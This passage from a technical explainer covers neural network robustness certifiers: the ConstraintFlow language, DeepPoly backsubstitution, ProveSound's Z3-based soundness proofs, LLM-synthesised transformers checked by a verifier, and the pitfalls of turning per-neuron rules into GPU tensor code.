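4. removes the replaced neurons from the active set and adds their neighbours in the chosen direction, unless these meet the stopping condition.

In the DeepPoly specification, the heart of `backsubs_upper` is

```
e.traverse(backward, priority, false, replace_upper)
```

Here `priority` returns a neuron's layer number, so the latest layer goes first. The stopping function is the constant `false`, so the traversal runs back to the inputs. The listing also attaches the condition `{e >= n}`, an invariant that matters only for the soundness proof. For y, the traversal proceeds as follows:

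| Round | Expression | Neurons to replace next |
|---|---|---|
| start | r1 + r2 | r1, r2 |
| 1 | h1/2 + h2/2 + 2 | h1, h2 |
| 2 | x1 + 2 | none, since only an input remains |

The expressions match the earlier calculation by hand. A final `map(concretize_upper)` replaces x1 by its upper bound, 1, and returns 3.

The priority function affects precision when a neuron takes inputs from several layers. Suppose the example network also has s = r1 and d = s − r1, so d is always 0. With DeepPoly's priority, s is replaced first, the expression becomes r1 − r1, and the bound is exactly 0. If r1 were replaced first, its lower bound 0 would be used because its coefficient is −1, leaving only s. Replacing s would then bring r1 back with a coefficient of 1, and its upper line would give d ≤ 2. Singh and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that breadth-first order is more precise than depth-first, but that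 depth-first allows more parallel computation.

### The Flow statement

The last line of the specification is

```
Flow(forward, -priority, false, DeepPoly);
```

It applies the DeepPoly transformer to the neurons, from the inputs towards the outputs. The minus sign reverses the order of the layer numbers, so that early layers go first and each neuron's inputs have bounds before the transformer is applied to that neuron. As in `traverse`, the third argument is a stopping function.

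Because the order is separate from the transformers, a designer can change it without changing the transformers' soundness proofs. This separation also allows analyses that run backwards. The certifier Vegas, for example, uses DeepPoly's transformers in the forward direction and a second set, with a reversed ReLU, in the backward direction to work out which inputs can lead to given outputs.

### What the type system rules out

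Before the program runs, a type checker rejects any transformer whose results don't fit the declared fields, such as one that returns r1 + r2 for the concrete bound l. It does accept a number or a single neuron where a `PolyExp` is expected, so the ReLU transformer can return 0 or `prev` for L and U.

The type checker also distinguishes values the certifier has computed from values it can only bound. Comparing two numbers gives a `Bool`, which a program can branch on, while comparing polyhedral expressions gives a constraint of type `Ct`, which it cannot. A designer can therefore branch on `prev[l] > 0` but not on `prev > 0`. The second test has a single answer when the network runs on one input, but a certifier covers many inputs at once, and the test may be true for some and false for others. Adding a polyhedral expression to a zonotope expression is also a type error.

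Singh and colleagues proved that every program that passes these checks terminates on every finite network and produces an updated shape for its neurons. The difficult case is `traverse`, which is a loop. They represent the active neurons as a binary number with one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, where neurons later in the graph have more significant digits. When r1 and r2 are active, the number is 110000, or 48. After one round, h1 and h2 are active and the number is 001100, or 12. Replacing a neuron removes its 1 and can add 1s only for earlier neurons, so the number falls in every round and the loop must end.

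A certifier can terminate and still give a wrong answer. For example, a transformer that returns `prev[u]` where it should return `prev[l]` passes the type checker, since both are numbers, and only a soundness proof would expose the mistake.

The types do not exclude division by zero either. Both tests in DeepPoly's ReLU transformer use strict inequalities, so a neuron whose input is exactly 0 on the whole input set reaches the third case, where u − l = 0. The theorem's guarantee of a result then depends on what value the language assigns to 0/0. Changing the second test to `prev[u] <= 0` would avoid the problem and keep the transformer sound.

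### New certifiers from small edits

BALANCE Cert, one of the designs in the 2025 soundness paper, keeps DeepPoly's shape but stops backsubstitution two layers back. The designer only has to replace the constant `false` in `traverse` with a stopping function. In a network with L layers of n neurons, total backsubstitution time falls from order n³L² to order n³L, because the work for each neuron no longer grows with depth. But stopping early loses precision. For example, stopping at h1 and h2 loosens the upper bound on y from 3 to 4.

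*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a compiler for ConstraintFlow, defines a family of certifiers of this kind. Each stops after p layers and differs from DeepPoly by one line.

BALANCE Cert also changes two other transformers. For an unstable ReLU, it chooses between the lower bounds 0 and `prev` by a rule based on `prev[l]` and `prev[u]`. For max pooling, which returns the largest of several neurons, it uses a new transformer from the 2024 paper. DeepPoly's original transformer returns a neuron if its lower bound is greater than the upper bounds of all the others, and otherwise uses concrete bounds. Singh and colleagues give the example of three inputs in [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. The third is always the largest, but its lower bound only equals the second's upper bound, so the original test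 fails and the lower polyhedral bound is the number 2. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" lets the transformer return the third neuron itself, which preserves its relation to earlier layers.

With the weaker test, several neurons can qualify at once, and BALANCE Cert then returns their average. This is harmless because two neurons can both qualify only if each one's lower bound is at least the other's upper bound, so both must have the same constant value.

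REUSE Cert saves time by caching the bounds obtained by backsubstitution and reusing them at later layers, as an existing implementation of DeepPoly does. In ConstraintFlow, this requires adding two fields, L_c and U_c, to the shape. The affine transformer first uses the cached bounds and runs `traverse` only if a heuristic indicates that the result is too loose.

Suppose the cached bounds go all the way back to the inputs. For y they lose nothing: r1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and r2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 add up to x1 + 2 in one step. But they can hide a cancellation. Let s1 = r1 + r2 and s2 = r1 − r2, and consider s1 − s2, which equals 2·r2. Full backsubstitution finds this and gives

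s1 − s2 = 2·r2 ≤ h2 + 2 = x1 − x2 + 2 ≤ 4,

which is the true maximum. The cached bounds are s1 ≤ x1 + 2 and s2 ≥ −x1/2 + x2/2 − 1. Subtracting them gives 3·x1/2 − x2/2 + 3, which can be as large as 5, because r1 no longer cancels.

SymPoly describes many certifiers at once. For an unstable ReLU, it writes the lower bound as

```
((1 + sym) / 2) * prev
```

As the noise variable runs from −1 to 1, the slope runs from 0 to 1, so a single soundness proof covers every slope. Each use of `sym` creates a new variable, so different neurons can have different slopes. Unlike α-CROWN, SymPoly doesn't determine which slopes to use, but Singh and colleagues suggest that a program could automatically search this family of transformers for the most precise one.

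PolyZ, which the compiler paper calls PolyZono, keeps polyhedral and zonotope bounds together. Its shape has DeepPoly's four fields and a zonotope expression Z. The affine transformer computes concrete bounds both ways and keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. It gets the lower bound from Z by using `map` to replace each noise term with minus the absolute value of its coefficient. For y, combining DeepZ's [−1, 3] with DeepPoly's [0, 3] gives [0, 3], so the zonotope doesn't tighten the bounds here. In other networks it might tighten l or u at a hidden neuron, which would also improve the polyhedral lines at the next ReLU.

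Adding fields to a shape takes very little work. The 2024 paper shows a shape with two lower and two upper polyhedral expressions, so a ReLU could keep both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h. The designer still has to decide which expressions backsubstitution should use, and that choice can add computation or lose precision.

### How long the specifications are

Singh and colleagues print the DeepPoly specification in 13 lines in the 2024 paper and in 20 in the soundness paper. The two listings differ only in their line breaks, as the longer one spreads the two transformers over nine lines instead of two. The compiler paper gives the length as "about 20 lines" in its text and 27 in its table of certifiers. In that table, intervals take 11 lines, DeepZ 14, REUSE Cert 25 and PolyZono 35. The longest of the eight specifications, which combines three domains, takes 67.

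According to the 2024 paper, existing libraries need more than 50 lines to define an abstract shape and thousands to implement the transformers. This comparison is unfairly favorable to ConstraintFlow, because a library also has to manage memory and run fast on large networks, whereas ConstraintFlow could not run a certifier on a real network until the compiler appeared. A fairer conclusion is that the mathematics is a small part of a certifier's code, and that a designer who can edit it separately has far less to check.

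### What the language leaves out

Each ConstraintFlow shape describes one neuron, so ConstraintFlow cannot express the multi-neuron relaxations that prove the exact bound for the example network. The constraint r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1 depends on how h1 and h2 are related, but the ReLU transformer for r1 receives only h1, and the one for r2 receives only h2. Singh and colleagues leave multi-neuron shapes to future work. The grammar also has no construct for gradient ascent or for splitting a problem into cases, so a designer can specify the bounds inside α,β-CROWN but not its search.

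Some certifiers need an optimisation that the language cannot perform. They use `solver(minimize, e1, e2)`, which calls an external solver to find the smallest value of e1 under the constraints e2. Vegas and RefineZono, a certifier based on zonotopes, both compute concrete bounds this way. The specification states the problem but does not check the solver's answer.

Designers can also write transformers for curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Proving these transformers sound is harder than writing them, because the formulas contain exponentials, and whether such a formula always holds may be undecidable.

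## How can a certifier's design be proved sound for networks of any depth?

A certifier takes the network as part of its input, so a soundness proof must cover every network a user might supply. Proving that DeepPoly's bounds hold for one image classifier would not show that they hold for another, because networks differ in depth, width and connections, and backsubstitution takes different steps on each.

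Traditional handwritten proofs require expertise in abstract interpretation. Each covers only the published version of one design, so it no longer applies if a programmer changes the rules, for example by stopping backsubstitution early to save time.

ProveSound, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates these proofs. It reads a certifier's ConstraintFlow specification and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check each transformer separately. It works on the specification because the usual libraries are too hard to verify directly. To verify one, a general program verifier such as Dafny would first have to separate the certifier's mathematics from the rest of the code.

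Giving Z3 a complete network would not work either. Such a network has every possible edge, with a weight of zero standing for a missing one. With 10,000 neurons, it has about 50 million edges, far too many for the solver.

### A few neurons in place of a whole network

ProveSound avoids this problem because a transformer updates one neuron and reads only a few others. If each transformer is sound, the induction over the network's operations makes the whole analysis sound. ProveSound therefore represents only the neurons that a transformer uses. It puts them in a symbolic DNN, a small graph in which the neurons' values, bounds and coefficients are unknowns instead of numbers. The check has four steps:

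1. **Create the symbolic DNN.** It starts with `curr`, the neuron being updated, and `prev`, its inputs. ProveSound assumes that the existing abstract shapes are correct and that `curr` is the result of applying the operation to `prev`.
2. **Expand it.** If the transformer looks inside a polyhedral bound with `map` or `traverse`, ProveSound adds the neurons in that bound and assumes that their shapes are correct too.
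3. **Execute the transformer symbolically.** This produces a formula for each field of the new shape.
4. **Query the solver.** ProveSound asks Z3 whether the assumptions imply that the new shape is correct.

Z3 searches for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the new shape. If no such values exist, the transformer is sound. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the expansion step with a variant of DeepPoly's ReLU transformer. When a ReLU's input is never negative, DeepPoly uses `prev` as the output's upper expression. The variant uses

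```
prev[U].map(replace_upper)
```

which refers to neurons further back. At first, the symbolic DNN contains `prev[U]` as a single unknown, so `map` has no terms to work on. ProveSound replaces it with

m0 + m1·n1 + m2·n2,

where the coefficients are unknowns and n1 and n2 are new neurons. The real tool allows many more terms, up to a limit set in advance.

ProveSound makes no assumption about where n1 and n2 are in the network, so the same symbolic DNN can represent part of a network of any depth. If `prev` is h1 in the example network, n1 and n2 are x1 and x2, with m0 = 0 and m1 = m2 = 1. If a bound has only one neuron, m2 = 0.

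### Checking one transformer by hand

Consider DeepPoly's transformer for an unstable ReLU, in the version that always uses 0 as the lower expression. Let p be the input and c = max(0, p) the output. The assumptions are

l < 0 < u and l ≤ p ≤ u.

The new shape has 0 as both lower bounds, u as the concrete upper bound, and the upper line as U. Three of the four conditions are immediate: max(0, p) is at least 0, which settles both lower bounds, and it is at most u because 0 and p are both at most u. The remaining condition is

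max(0, p) ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

If p ≤ 0, the left side is 0. The right side is at least 0 because u and u − l are positive and p − l is not negative.

If p > 0, the left side is p. Multiplying both sides by u − l, which is positive, gives

p(u − l) ≤ u(p − l).

Subtracting pu from both sides leaves −pl ≤ −ul. Since −l is positive, dividing by it gives p ≤ u, which is one of the assumptions. The transformer is therefore sound for every unstable ReLU in every network.

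Now suppose a designer makes a mistake. The upper line is the sum of a slope term and an intercept:

u(p − l)/(u − l) = up/(u − l) − ul/(u − l).

If the designer leaves out the intercept, the condition becomes max(0, p) ≤ up/(u − l). It fails at l = −2, u = 2, p = 1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2. Z3 returns counterexamples like this one.

The example network produces exactly this case. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 = 1 and r1 = 1, but the faulty line gives r1 ≤ 1/2. Backsubstitution with this line gives

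y ≤ h1/2 + h2/2 = x1 ≤ 1,

so the certifier would "prove" y ≤ 1 even though y reaches 2.

### Invariants for backsubstitution

The ReLU check is simple because the transformer has no loop. But DeepPoly's affine transformer uses `traverse`, which repeats its replacement step until it reaches the inputs. The number of repetitions depends on the network's depth, which is unknown during the proof, so ProveSound cannot execute the loop step by step.

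Instead, the designer supplies an invariant, a condition that should hold before and after every round. For DeepPoly's upper bound, the invariant is `{e >= n}`, which means that the current expression e is at least the value of the neuron n that the certifier is bounding. ProveSound checks the invariant in two stages.

The loop begins with e equal to the neuron's formula, b + w1·n1 + … + wk·nk. This formula equals n, so e ≥ n holds initially.

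ProveSound takes an arbitrary expression e with e ≥ n and applies the replacement function once to get a new expression e′. Z3 then checks whether e′ ≥ n must hold.

DeepPoly passes the second check because its replacement rule for upper bounds never lowers the expression, so e′ ≥ e ≥ n.

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of rounds, so a finite check can cover networks of any depth. In the example network, the successive expressions r1 + r2, h1/2 + h2/2 + 2 and x1 + 2 are all at least y.

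ProveSound then represents the loop's result as a new expression with unknown coefficients and assumes that this expression satisfies the invariant. The transformer's last step, `map(concretize_upper)`, replaces each remaining neuron with a concrete bound. This replacement also can only raise the expression's value, so the resulting number is a valid upper bound on n.

The designer cannot make an unsound transformer pass by supplying a false invariant. For example, suppose `replace_upper` mistakenly used L for positive coefficients. Let e be the single neuron m, whose bounds are L = 0 and U = 2, and let n = m = 1. Then e ≥ n before the round, but e′ = 0 < n afterwards, so the second check fails.

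An invariant can also be true but too weak. The condition `{e >= n - 1}` passes both checks for DeepPoly, but it guarantees only that the final bound is at least n − 1. With this invariant, ProveSound would fail to prove that a sound transformer is sound, and Z3's counterexample might contain a result that the real loop never produces.

The `solver` construct, which calls an external optimiser, raises a similar difficulty. When a certifier uses it to minimise an expression, ProveSound assumes only that the result is no greater than the expression wherever the constraints hold. The proof therefore relies on the optimiser returning a valid bound.

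### What the theorems guarantee

Singh and colleagues prove two theorems about ProveSound. By the soundness theorem, if ProveSound verifies a well-typed specification, then running that specification on any network within the tool's limits preserves the soundness constraints at every neuron. To prove this, they show that the unknowns in the symbolic DNN can always be set to match the relevant part of the real network. Expanding the symbolic DNN and executing the transformer both preserve this match.

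The completeness theorem is the converse for specifications that use neither `traverse` nor `solver`. ProveSound can prove any such specification that is sound on every network within the limits. The theorem covers DeepPoly's ReLU transformer but not its affine transformer. It also doesn't guarantee that a proof will finish in reasonable time. The queries involve products of unknown real numbers. Such problems are decidable, but the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

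The limits apply to the number of neurons in the previous layer and the number of terms in a polyhedral or noise expression. Depth has no explicit limit. In a plain chain of layers, DeepPoly's backsubstitution works on one layer's neurons at a time, so limiting width also limits the length of its expressions.

For zonotopes, however, the limit on length can indirectly restrict depth. Each unstable ReLU adds a noise variable, and neurons in later layers can depend on all of them. A deep network can therefore exceed a limit of 2,048 terms even if each layer is narrow. The theorem then doesn't strictly apply, although the usual soundness argument doesn't depend on the number of terms.

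Singh and colleagues left sigmoid and tanh out of the experiments because the verification problem for them may be undecidable. For future work, they suggest using a δ-complete solver, which either proves that no counterexample exists or finds values that satisfy the conditions to within a small tolerance δ. Its proofs are still valid, but a counterexample it reports may be false.

Finally, the proof is about the rules in the specification, applied to real numbers. It doesn't cover floating-point rounding.

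### How long the proofs take

Singh and colleagues tested ProveSound on IBP, DeepPoly/CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope, which combines zonotopes with intervals. They also verified newer designs, including BALANCE Cert, REUSE Cert, SymPoly and PolyZ. All experiments ran on a single Intel i9 processor with 64 GB of memory.

To test whether ProveSound detects errors, random bugs were automatically inserted into the specifications. The table shows how many seconds the solver took to prove the correct transformer sound and to find an inserted bug. MaxPool had at most 10 inputs, and affine neurons had at most 2,048.

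| Certifier | ReLU: proof | ReLU: bug | MaxPool: proof | MaxPool: bug | Affine: proof | Affine: bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.49 | 0.36 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 541 | 184 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 1.53 | 0.07 | 197 | 1,396 | 890 | 9.8 |
| DeepZ | 0.53 | 0.34 | 365 | 1,781 | 855 | 833 |
| RefineZono | 0.98 | 0.07 | 376 | 1,452 | 330 | 153 |
| Vegas (backward) | 0.58 | 0.22 | – | – | 25 | 26 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.00 | 0.34 | 10.6 | 2.9 | – | – |

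The dashes have different causes. Vegas had no published backward transformer for MaxPool, and Hybrid Zonotope builds its affine transformer from simpler operations.

Every proof in the table took less than 15 minutes. That is acceptable because a designer has to run each proof only once for each version of a transformer, not for each network.

ProveSound is fastest on primitive operations, which take one or two inputs. The paper says these proofs take fractions of a second, which is true of 21 of the 30 it reports. Most of the others took one to three seconds, but the proof for RefineZono's multiplication took 17 seconds.

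MaxPool takes longer because the solver has to account for which input is largest. In their 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues encode the statement "n has the greatest lower bound" as two conditions. The lower bound of n must equal the lower bound of at least one input and be at least as large as every input's lower bound. With ten inputs, the first condition has ten alternatives.

Proof time also depends on the type of domain. For DeepZ and RefineZono, Z3 must prove that for all values of the neurons, some choice of noise variables reproduces them. This combination of "for all" and "there exists" is harder for Z3. DeepPoly's affine transformer requires the extra invariant checks. These times don't measure how fast the certifier runs on a network.

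To test how the affine proofs scale, Singh and colleagues varied the limit on layer width and expression length from 32 to 8,192. A layer of 8,192 neurons that each take 8,192 inputs has about 67 million weights. They consider this large enough for most networks that existing certifiers handle. The theorem doesn't automatically cover wider layers, so a user with one would need to repeat the proof with a higher limit.

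They also wrote and verified transformers for five operations that existing certifiers did not support: ReLU6, absolute value, HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish. Each proof for the six existing certifiers took between 0.2 and 5.3 seconds.

A designer can miss details such as the dip in HardSwish. The function is 0 for x ≤ −3, x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x above 3. It falls to −3/8 at x = −1.5 before rising again, so its minimum over an interval may not be at either endpoint. On [−3, 0], for example, it is 0 at both endpoints. The verified DeepPoly transformer therefore uses −3/8 as the lower bound whenever the input range includes values between −3 and 3.

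The bug experiments show that ProveSound can reject unsound specifications, but they don't show how common errors are in published certifiers. Mistakes that experts overlook may matter only in rare cases, unlike random changes, which may break a rule on many inputs. Finding unknown errors in certifiers that people use would be stronger evidence that the tool is useful in practice.

### Accepting transformers written by language models

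An automatic soundness check also lets us use abstract transformers from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) ask a large language model to write the transformers and use ProveSound to decide which to accept.

The model receives a description of the operation and the abstract domain, the grammar of ConstraintFlow, and two examples of verified transformers. It proposes several candidate transformers. A program checks their syntax and types, and a second model tries to repair any errors. ProveSound then checks whether the valid candidates are sound. The search ends if one is; otherwise, the system adds the least unsound candidate and its counterexamples to the next prompt.

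To rank unsound candidates, Gu and colleagues measure how far the true output falls outside the proposed bounds. If the operation is f and the new shape is (l′, u′, L′, U′), the violation at an input x is

max(0, f(x) − u′) + max(0, l′ − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − U′) + max(0, L′ − f(x)).

The system computes this at a sample of points in each counterexample. It gives more weight to points where f is steep and uses the largest weighted violation as the candidate's cost.

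Their main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. When the input range [l, u] extends beyond both −3 and 3, one candidate from the model Llama 4 Maverick used the same line for both polyhedral bounds:

L′ = U′ = (x − l)/(u − l).

For l = −4 and u = 4, this is x/8 + 1/2. The line gives an upper bound of 7/8 at x = 3, where HardSigmoid equals 1, and a lower bound of 1/8 at x = −3, where it equals 0. The candidate's cost function value across three counterexamples was 0.023.

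The two bounds need different lines. One sound choice is

L′ = (x + 3)/(u + 3) and U′ = (x − l)/(3 − l).

For the same range, the lower line is (x + 3)/7 and the upper line is (x + 4)/7. The lower line reaches 0 at x = −3 and 1 at x = 4, while the upper line reaches 0 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 3, so HardSigmoid stays between them.

Gu and colleagues prove that the search converges if each refinement lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount λ. With λ = 0.0001, the value they use, a candidate with cost 0.023 would need at most 230 refinements. However, the theorem assumes the hardest part, which is that a language model will keep finding such improvements, and nothing guarantees this. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of attempts. The cost also depends on sampled points, so a cost of zero would not by itself prove soundness.

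Gu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 produced a sound HardSigmoid transformer without needing counterexamples, while GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed feedback. They repeated each task and reported the best run, so the results do not show how often a run succeeds.

The synthesis paper describes HardSigmoid as having no earlier sound DeepPoly transformer, but Singh and colleagues' ProveSound paper had reported verifying one earlier the same year. The synthesis result is therefore better evidence that a model can produce a sound transformer than that it can discover a new one.

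Gu and colleagues also measured the transformers' precision, as the share of correctly classified images whose robustness the certifier proved. For ReLU and HardTanh, GPT-5's transformers had the same precision as the handwritten ones and computed the same bounds. Precision varied widely for other operations. On networks with three or four layers, it was 94 per cent for one GELU network on MNIST, 14 per cent for an ELU network on MNIST, and 12 per cent for a HardSwish network on CIFAR-10. In the MNIST tests, each pixel could change by only 0.005, a twentieth of the radius in the local robustness example at the start.

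GELU, ELU and sigmoid also required a different soundness check, because Z3 could not handle their formulas. GELU is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Gu and colleagues checked the transformers for these three functions by hand, but they wrongly state that GELU is monotonic, meaning that it never decreases as x grows, and that its values at the endpoints therefore give the concrete bounds.

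GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises. On [−2, 0], its endpoint values are about −0.05 and 0, so the interval between them misses the minimum. A transformer that follows the published description is therefore unsound, and the precision figures for GELU may include invalid proofs. The fix, which the verified HardSwish transformer uses, is to take the function's minimum as the lower bound whenever the input range might contain the point where it occurs.

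## Why is a neuron-level definition hard to run as tensor code?

A ConstraintFlow specification gives the rule for one neuron. Running it directly means applying that rule to each neuron in a loop, which gives the right bounds but is far too slow.

In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, one round of backsubstitution for a single layer can require a billion multiplications. Each of the layer's 1,000 neurons has a bound with up to 1,000 terms, and replacing one term brings in up to 1,000 new coefficients. A Python loop that does ten million multiplications a second needs 100 seconds for the round, and the whole analysis takes dozens of rounds. A GPU can do a billion multiplications in about a millisecond, but only if the program expresses them as a few operations on large arrays, called tensors.

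Backsubstitution suits a GPU well. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that it reads only the bounds of earlier layers, so all the neurons in a layer can go through it at the same time. Writing it as array code is difficult because this raises questions that never come up for a single neuron.

### From a sum to a matrix product

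Suppose for now that the certifier replaces every neuron by its lower expression L, whatever the sign of its coefficient, and leave the constants aside. In a network with n neurons, a polyhedral expression is then a list v of n coefficients, an array of shape [n]. The lower expressions of all the neurons form an array L of shape [n, n], whose row j holds the coefficients of neuron j's expression. After one round, the coefficient of neuron k is

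v′_k = Σ_j v_j · L_jk.

To compute this with array operations, a program

1. copies v along a new axis to get shape [n, n], so that v_j stands beside every entry of row j,
2. multiplies the result by L, entry by entry, and
3. sums over j, which leaves shape [n].

Now take a layer of m neurons. Their expressions form an array V of shape [m, n]. The program copies V n times to get shape [m, n, n]. It also has to copy L m times, a step that has no counterpart for a single neuron. It then multiplies the two arrays and sums over the middle axis:

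V′_ik = Σ_j V_ij · L_jk.

This is the definition of the matrix product V·L, which numerical libraries can compute without building the array of shape [m, n, n]. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, that array has 100 billion entries and takes up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while V, L and the result together take up less than half a gigabyte.

DeepPoly's real rule uses U or L depending on the sign of each coefficient. For an upper bound, one round therefore computes V⁺·U + V⁻·L, where V⁺ keeps only the positive entries of V and V⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. In the example network, with the neurons in the order x1, x2, h1, h2, r1, r2, y, the upper bound on y starts as (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). One round turns it into (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0), which represents h1/2 + h2/2, and the constant 2 is stored separately.

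Users usually certify a batch of b inputs together. Singh and colleagues explain in their compiler paper that arrays whose values differ between inputs gain an axis of length b, while arrays that depend only on the network do not. The affine rows of L contain the network's weights and depend only on the network, but the rows for unstable ReLUs also depend on l and u, so the paper is only partly right to give L as an example of the second kind. On the full input square, h1 ranges over [−2, 2] and the upper line for r1 has slope 1/2. If both input coordinates lie in [0, 1] instead, h1 ranges over [0, 2], the ReLU is stable and the slope is 1. A batch containing both input sets needs two versions of that row but only one copy of the weights.

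The new axis also changes the numbering of the others. Counting from 0, the sum runs over axis 0 for one neuron, axis 1 for a layer and axis 2 for a batch. Code that sums over axis 1 is correct for a layer, but on a batch it adds up the bounds of different neurons.

### Four answers from the same two arrays

Some of these mistakes produce an error message because the shapes no longer fit. Others produce a wrong answer of the right shape.

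Let v = [1, 10] hold the coefficients of two neurons whose bounds are the rows of [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The correct result is 1·[1, 2] + 10·[3, 4] = [31, 42]. To get it, the program must match the entries of v with the rows of the matrix and then add the rows together. It could also match them with the columns, and it could sum along the other axis:

| Entries of v multiply | Product | Adding the rows together | Adding up within each row |
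|---|---|---|---|
| the rows | [[1, 2], [30, 40]] | [31, 42] | [3, 70] |
| the columns | [[1, 20], [3, 40]] | [4, 60] | [21, 43] |

All four results have the same shape, so an array library cannot determine which one the programmer meant. When an operation combines arrays of different shapes, the library repeats the smaller one to fit, which is called broadcasting. NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used array libraries, match a list with the last axis of a matrix, here the columns. A programmer who writes `v * L` and adds the rows together therefore gets [4, 60].

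L has one row and one column for every neuron, so it is always square. Matching v with the wrong axis therefore doesn't cause the size mismatch that would usually stop the program if the numbers of rows and columns differed.

Suppose p1 = x1 + 2·x2 and p2 = 3·x1 + 4·x2, with both inputs in [0, 1], and let q = p1 + 10·p2. The correct expression is q = 31·x1 + 42·x2, which reaches its maximum of 73 when both inputs are 1. The faulty code computes 4·x1 + 60·x2, whose maximum is 64, so a certifier that runs this code will "prove" the false bound q ≤ 70. ProveSound cannot catch the mistake because the rule for one neuron is still correct, and the error is in array code that ProveSound never reads.

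Tests can also miss this mistake. If x1 is fixed at 0, the faulty maximum is 60 and the true one is 42, so the bound is loose but valid. The result [3, 70] is also wrong, but its maximum on the unit square is 73, which is correct. The example network would not expose any of the three mistakes. When the certifier replaces h1 and h2 in the upper bound on y, their coefficients are equal and the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] is symmetric, so the correct calculation and the three faulty ones all give x1 + 2.

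Specialists also make this kind of mistake. Singh and colleagues write the product for a whole layer as V·Lᵀ, where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped, but given how they define the axes, it should be V·L. The mistake appears to be only in the explanation, since their proof of the rule that turns such sums into matrix products orders the axes correctly. Their compiler, Neuton, is meant to make these choices for the programmer.

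### Mostly empty arrays

The matrix product avoids the array of shape [m, n, n], but V and L are still wasteful because most of their entries are 0. When DeepPoly works backwards through a plain chain of layers, each expression contains neurons from only one layer at a time. In the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, a full row of V has 10,000 entries, at most 1,000 of them nonzero. Multiplying only the blocks needed takes 1 billion multiplications, compared with 100 billion for the full arrays.

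The nonzero entries form rectangular blocks whose sides are the widths of the layers, and the type of layer determines the pattern inside each block:

- A fully connected layer gives a dense block, with a separate weight in nearly every position.
- A ReLU layer gives a diagonal block, because each output depends on one input. For 1,000 neurons, the block has a million positions and at most 1,000 nonzero entries.
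- A convolutional layer, which slides one small grid of weights across an image, repeats the same few numbers in shifted positions. A 3 × 3 grid on a 28 × 28 image gives 676 outputs. The block has 529,984 positions, of which 6,084 can be nonzero, and these contain only nine different values.

Backsubstitution changes the patterns as it proceeds. Müller and colleagues describe a neuron that depends on a 3 × 3 window in the previous layer. If each neuron in that window depends on a 2 × 2 window one layer further back, the original neuron depends on a 4 × 4 window there. In general, a window of width w grows to (w − 1)·s + f, where f is the width of the grid of weights and s is the number of positions the grid moves at each step. The window's place in the image also differs from neuron to neuron, so the program has to compute where each window begins.

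General-purpose sparse formats save space by storing only some of the entries, but they store these patterns inefficiently. Coordinate format (COO) and compressed sparse row (CSR), for example, can't exploit the fact that entries form a block. COO stores a row number and a column number with each value, so a dense block of a million weights takes three million numbers. CSR stores a column number with each value and marks where each row starts, so the same block takes about two million.

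BCSR (block compressed sparse row) stores a matrix as blocks that must all be the same size. If a network's layers have 784, 500 and 10 neurons, the largest square block that divides every width exactly is 2 × 2. The weights between the 784 and the 500 neurons are then split into 98,000 blocks. Where the matrix is diagonal, half the entries in each stored 2 × 2 block would be zeros.

All three formats also treat a missing entry as 0. This is right for coefficients, where 0 means that a neuron doesn't appear in the expression, but wrong for concrete bounds. There, a missing entry means that no bound has been computed yet, so the lower bound should be −∞ and the upper bound +∞. If a program reads the missing upper bound of h1 as 0, DeepPoly's ReLU transformer can produce bounds that fix r1 at 0, even though r1 can be as large as 2.

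### How hand-written libraries cope

Programmers have dealt with these problems by choosing a few certifiers and writing the array code for each by hand, in tools such as ERAN, GPUPoly, auto_LiRPA and IVAN.

The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* runs DeepZ, DeepPoly and refined versions of both, RefineZono and RefinePoly, which call LP and MILP solvers. RefinePoly also uses PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints. The numerical work runs in ELINA, a separate C library of abstract domains. For convolutional networks, the CPU version of DeepPoly stores each expression as pairs of a neuron's index and its coefficient. This avoids storing zero coefficients, but Müller and colleagues note that scattered pairs don't suit hardware that applies one instruction to many adjacent numbers.

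GPUPoly, which is included in ERAN, was written to solve this problem. For each neuron, it finds the window of earlier neurons that the neuron's bound can involve, packs their coefficients into a small dense matrix, and multiplies the matrices with custom GPU code. In a residual network, where a layer's output can travel along two branches that later rejoin, GPUPoly follows each branch separately and then adds the coefficients, which requires lining up windows that may differ in size. If the matrix of expressions does not fit in GPU memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in portions.

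GPUPoly also avoids a lot of backsubstitution. It runs interval analysis first, and if the intervals already show that a ReLU is stable, it removes that neuron's row from the matrix. DeepPoly handles stable ReLUs exactly, so tighter bounds on their inputs would not improve the result. Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and can certify a network with nearly a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. But the shortcut does not always help. Serre, Müller and colleagues report in the poster *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly on networks trained against PGD attacks.

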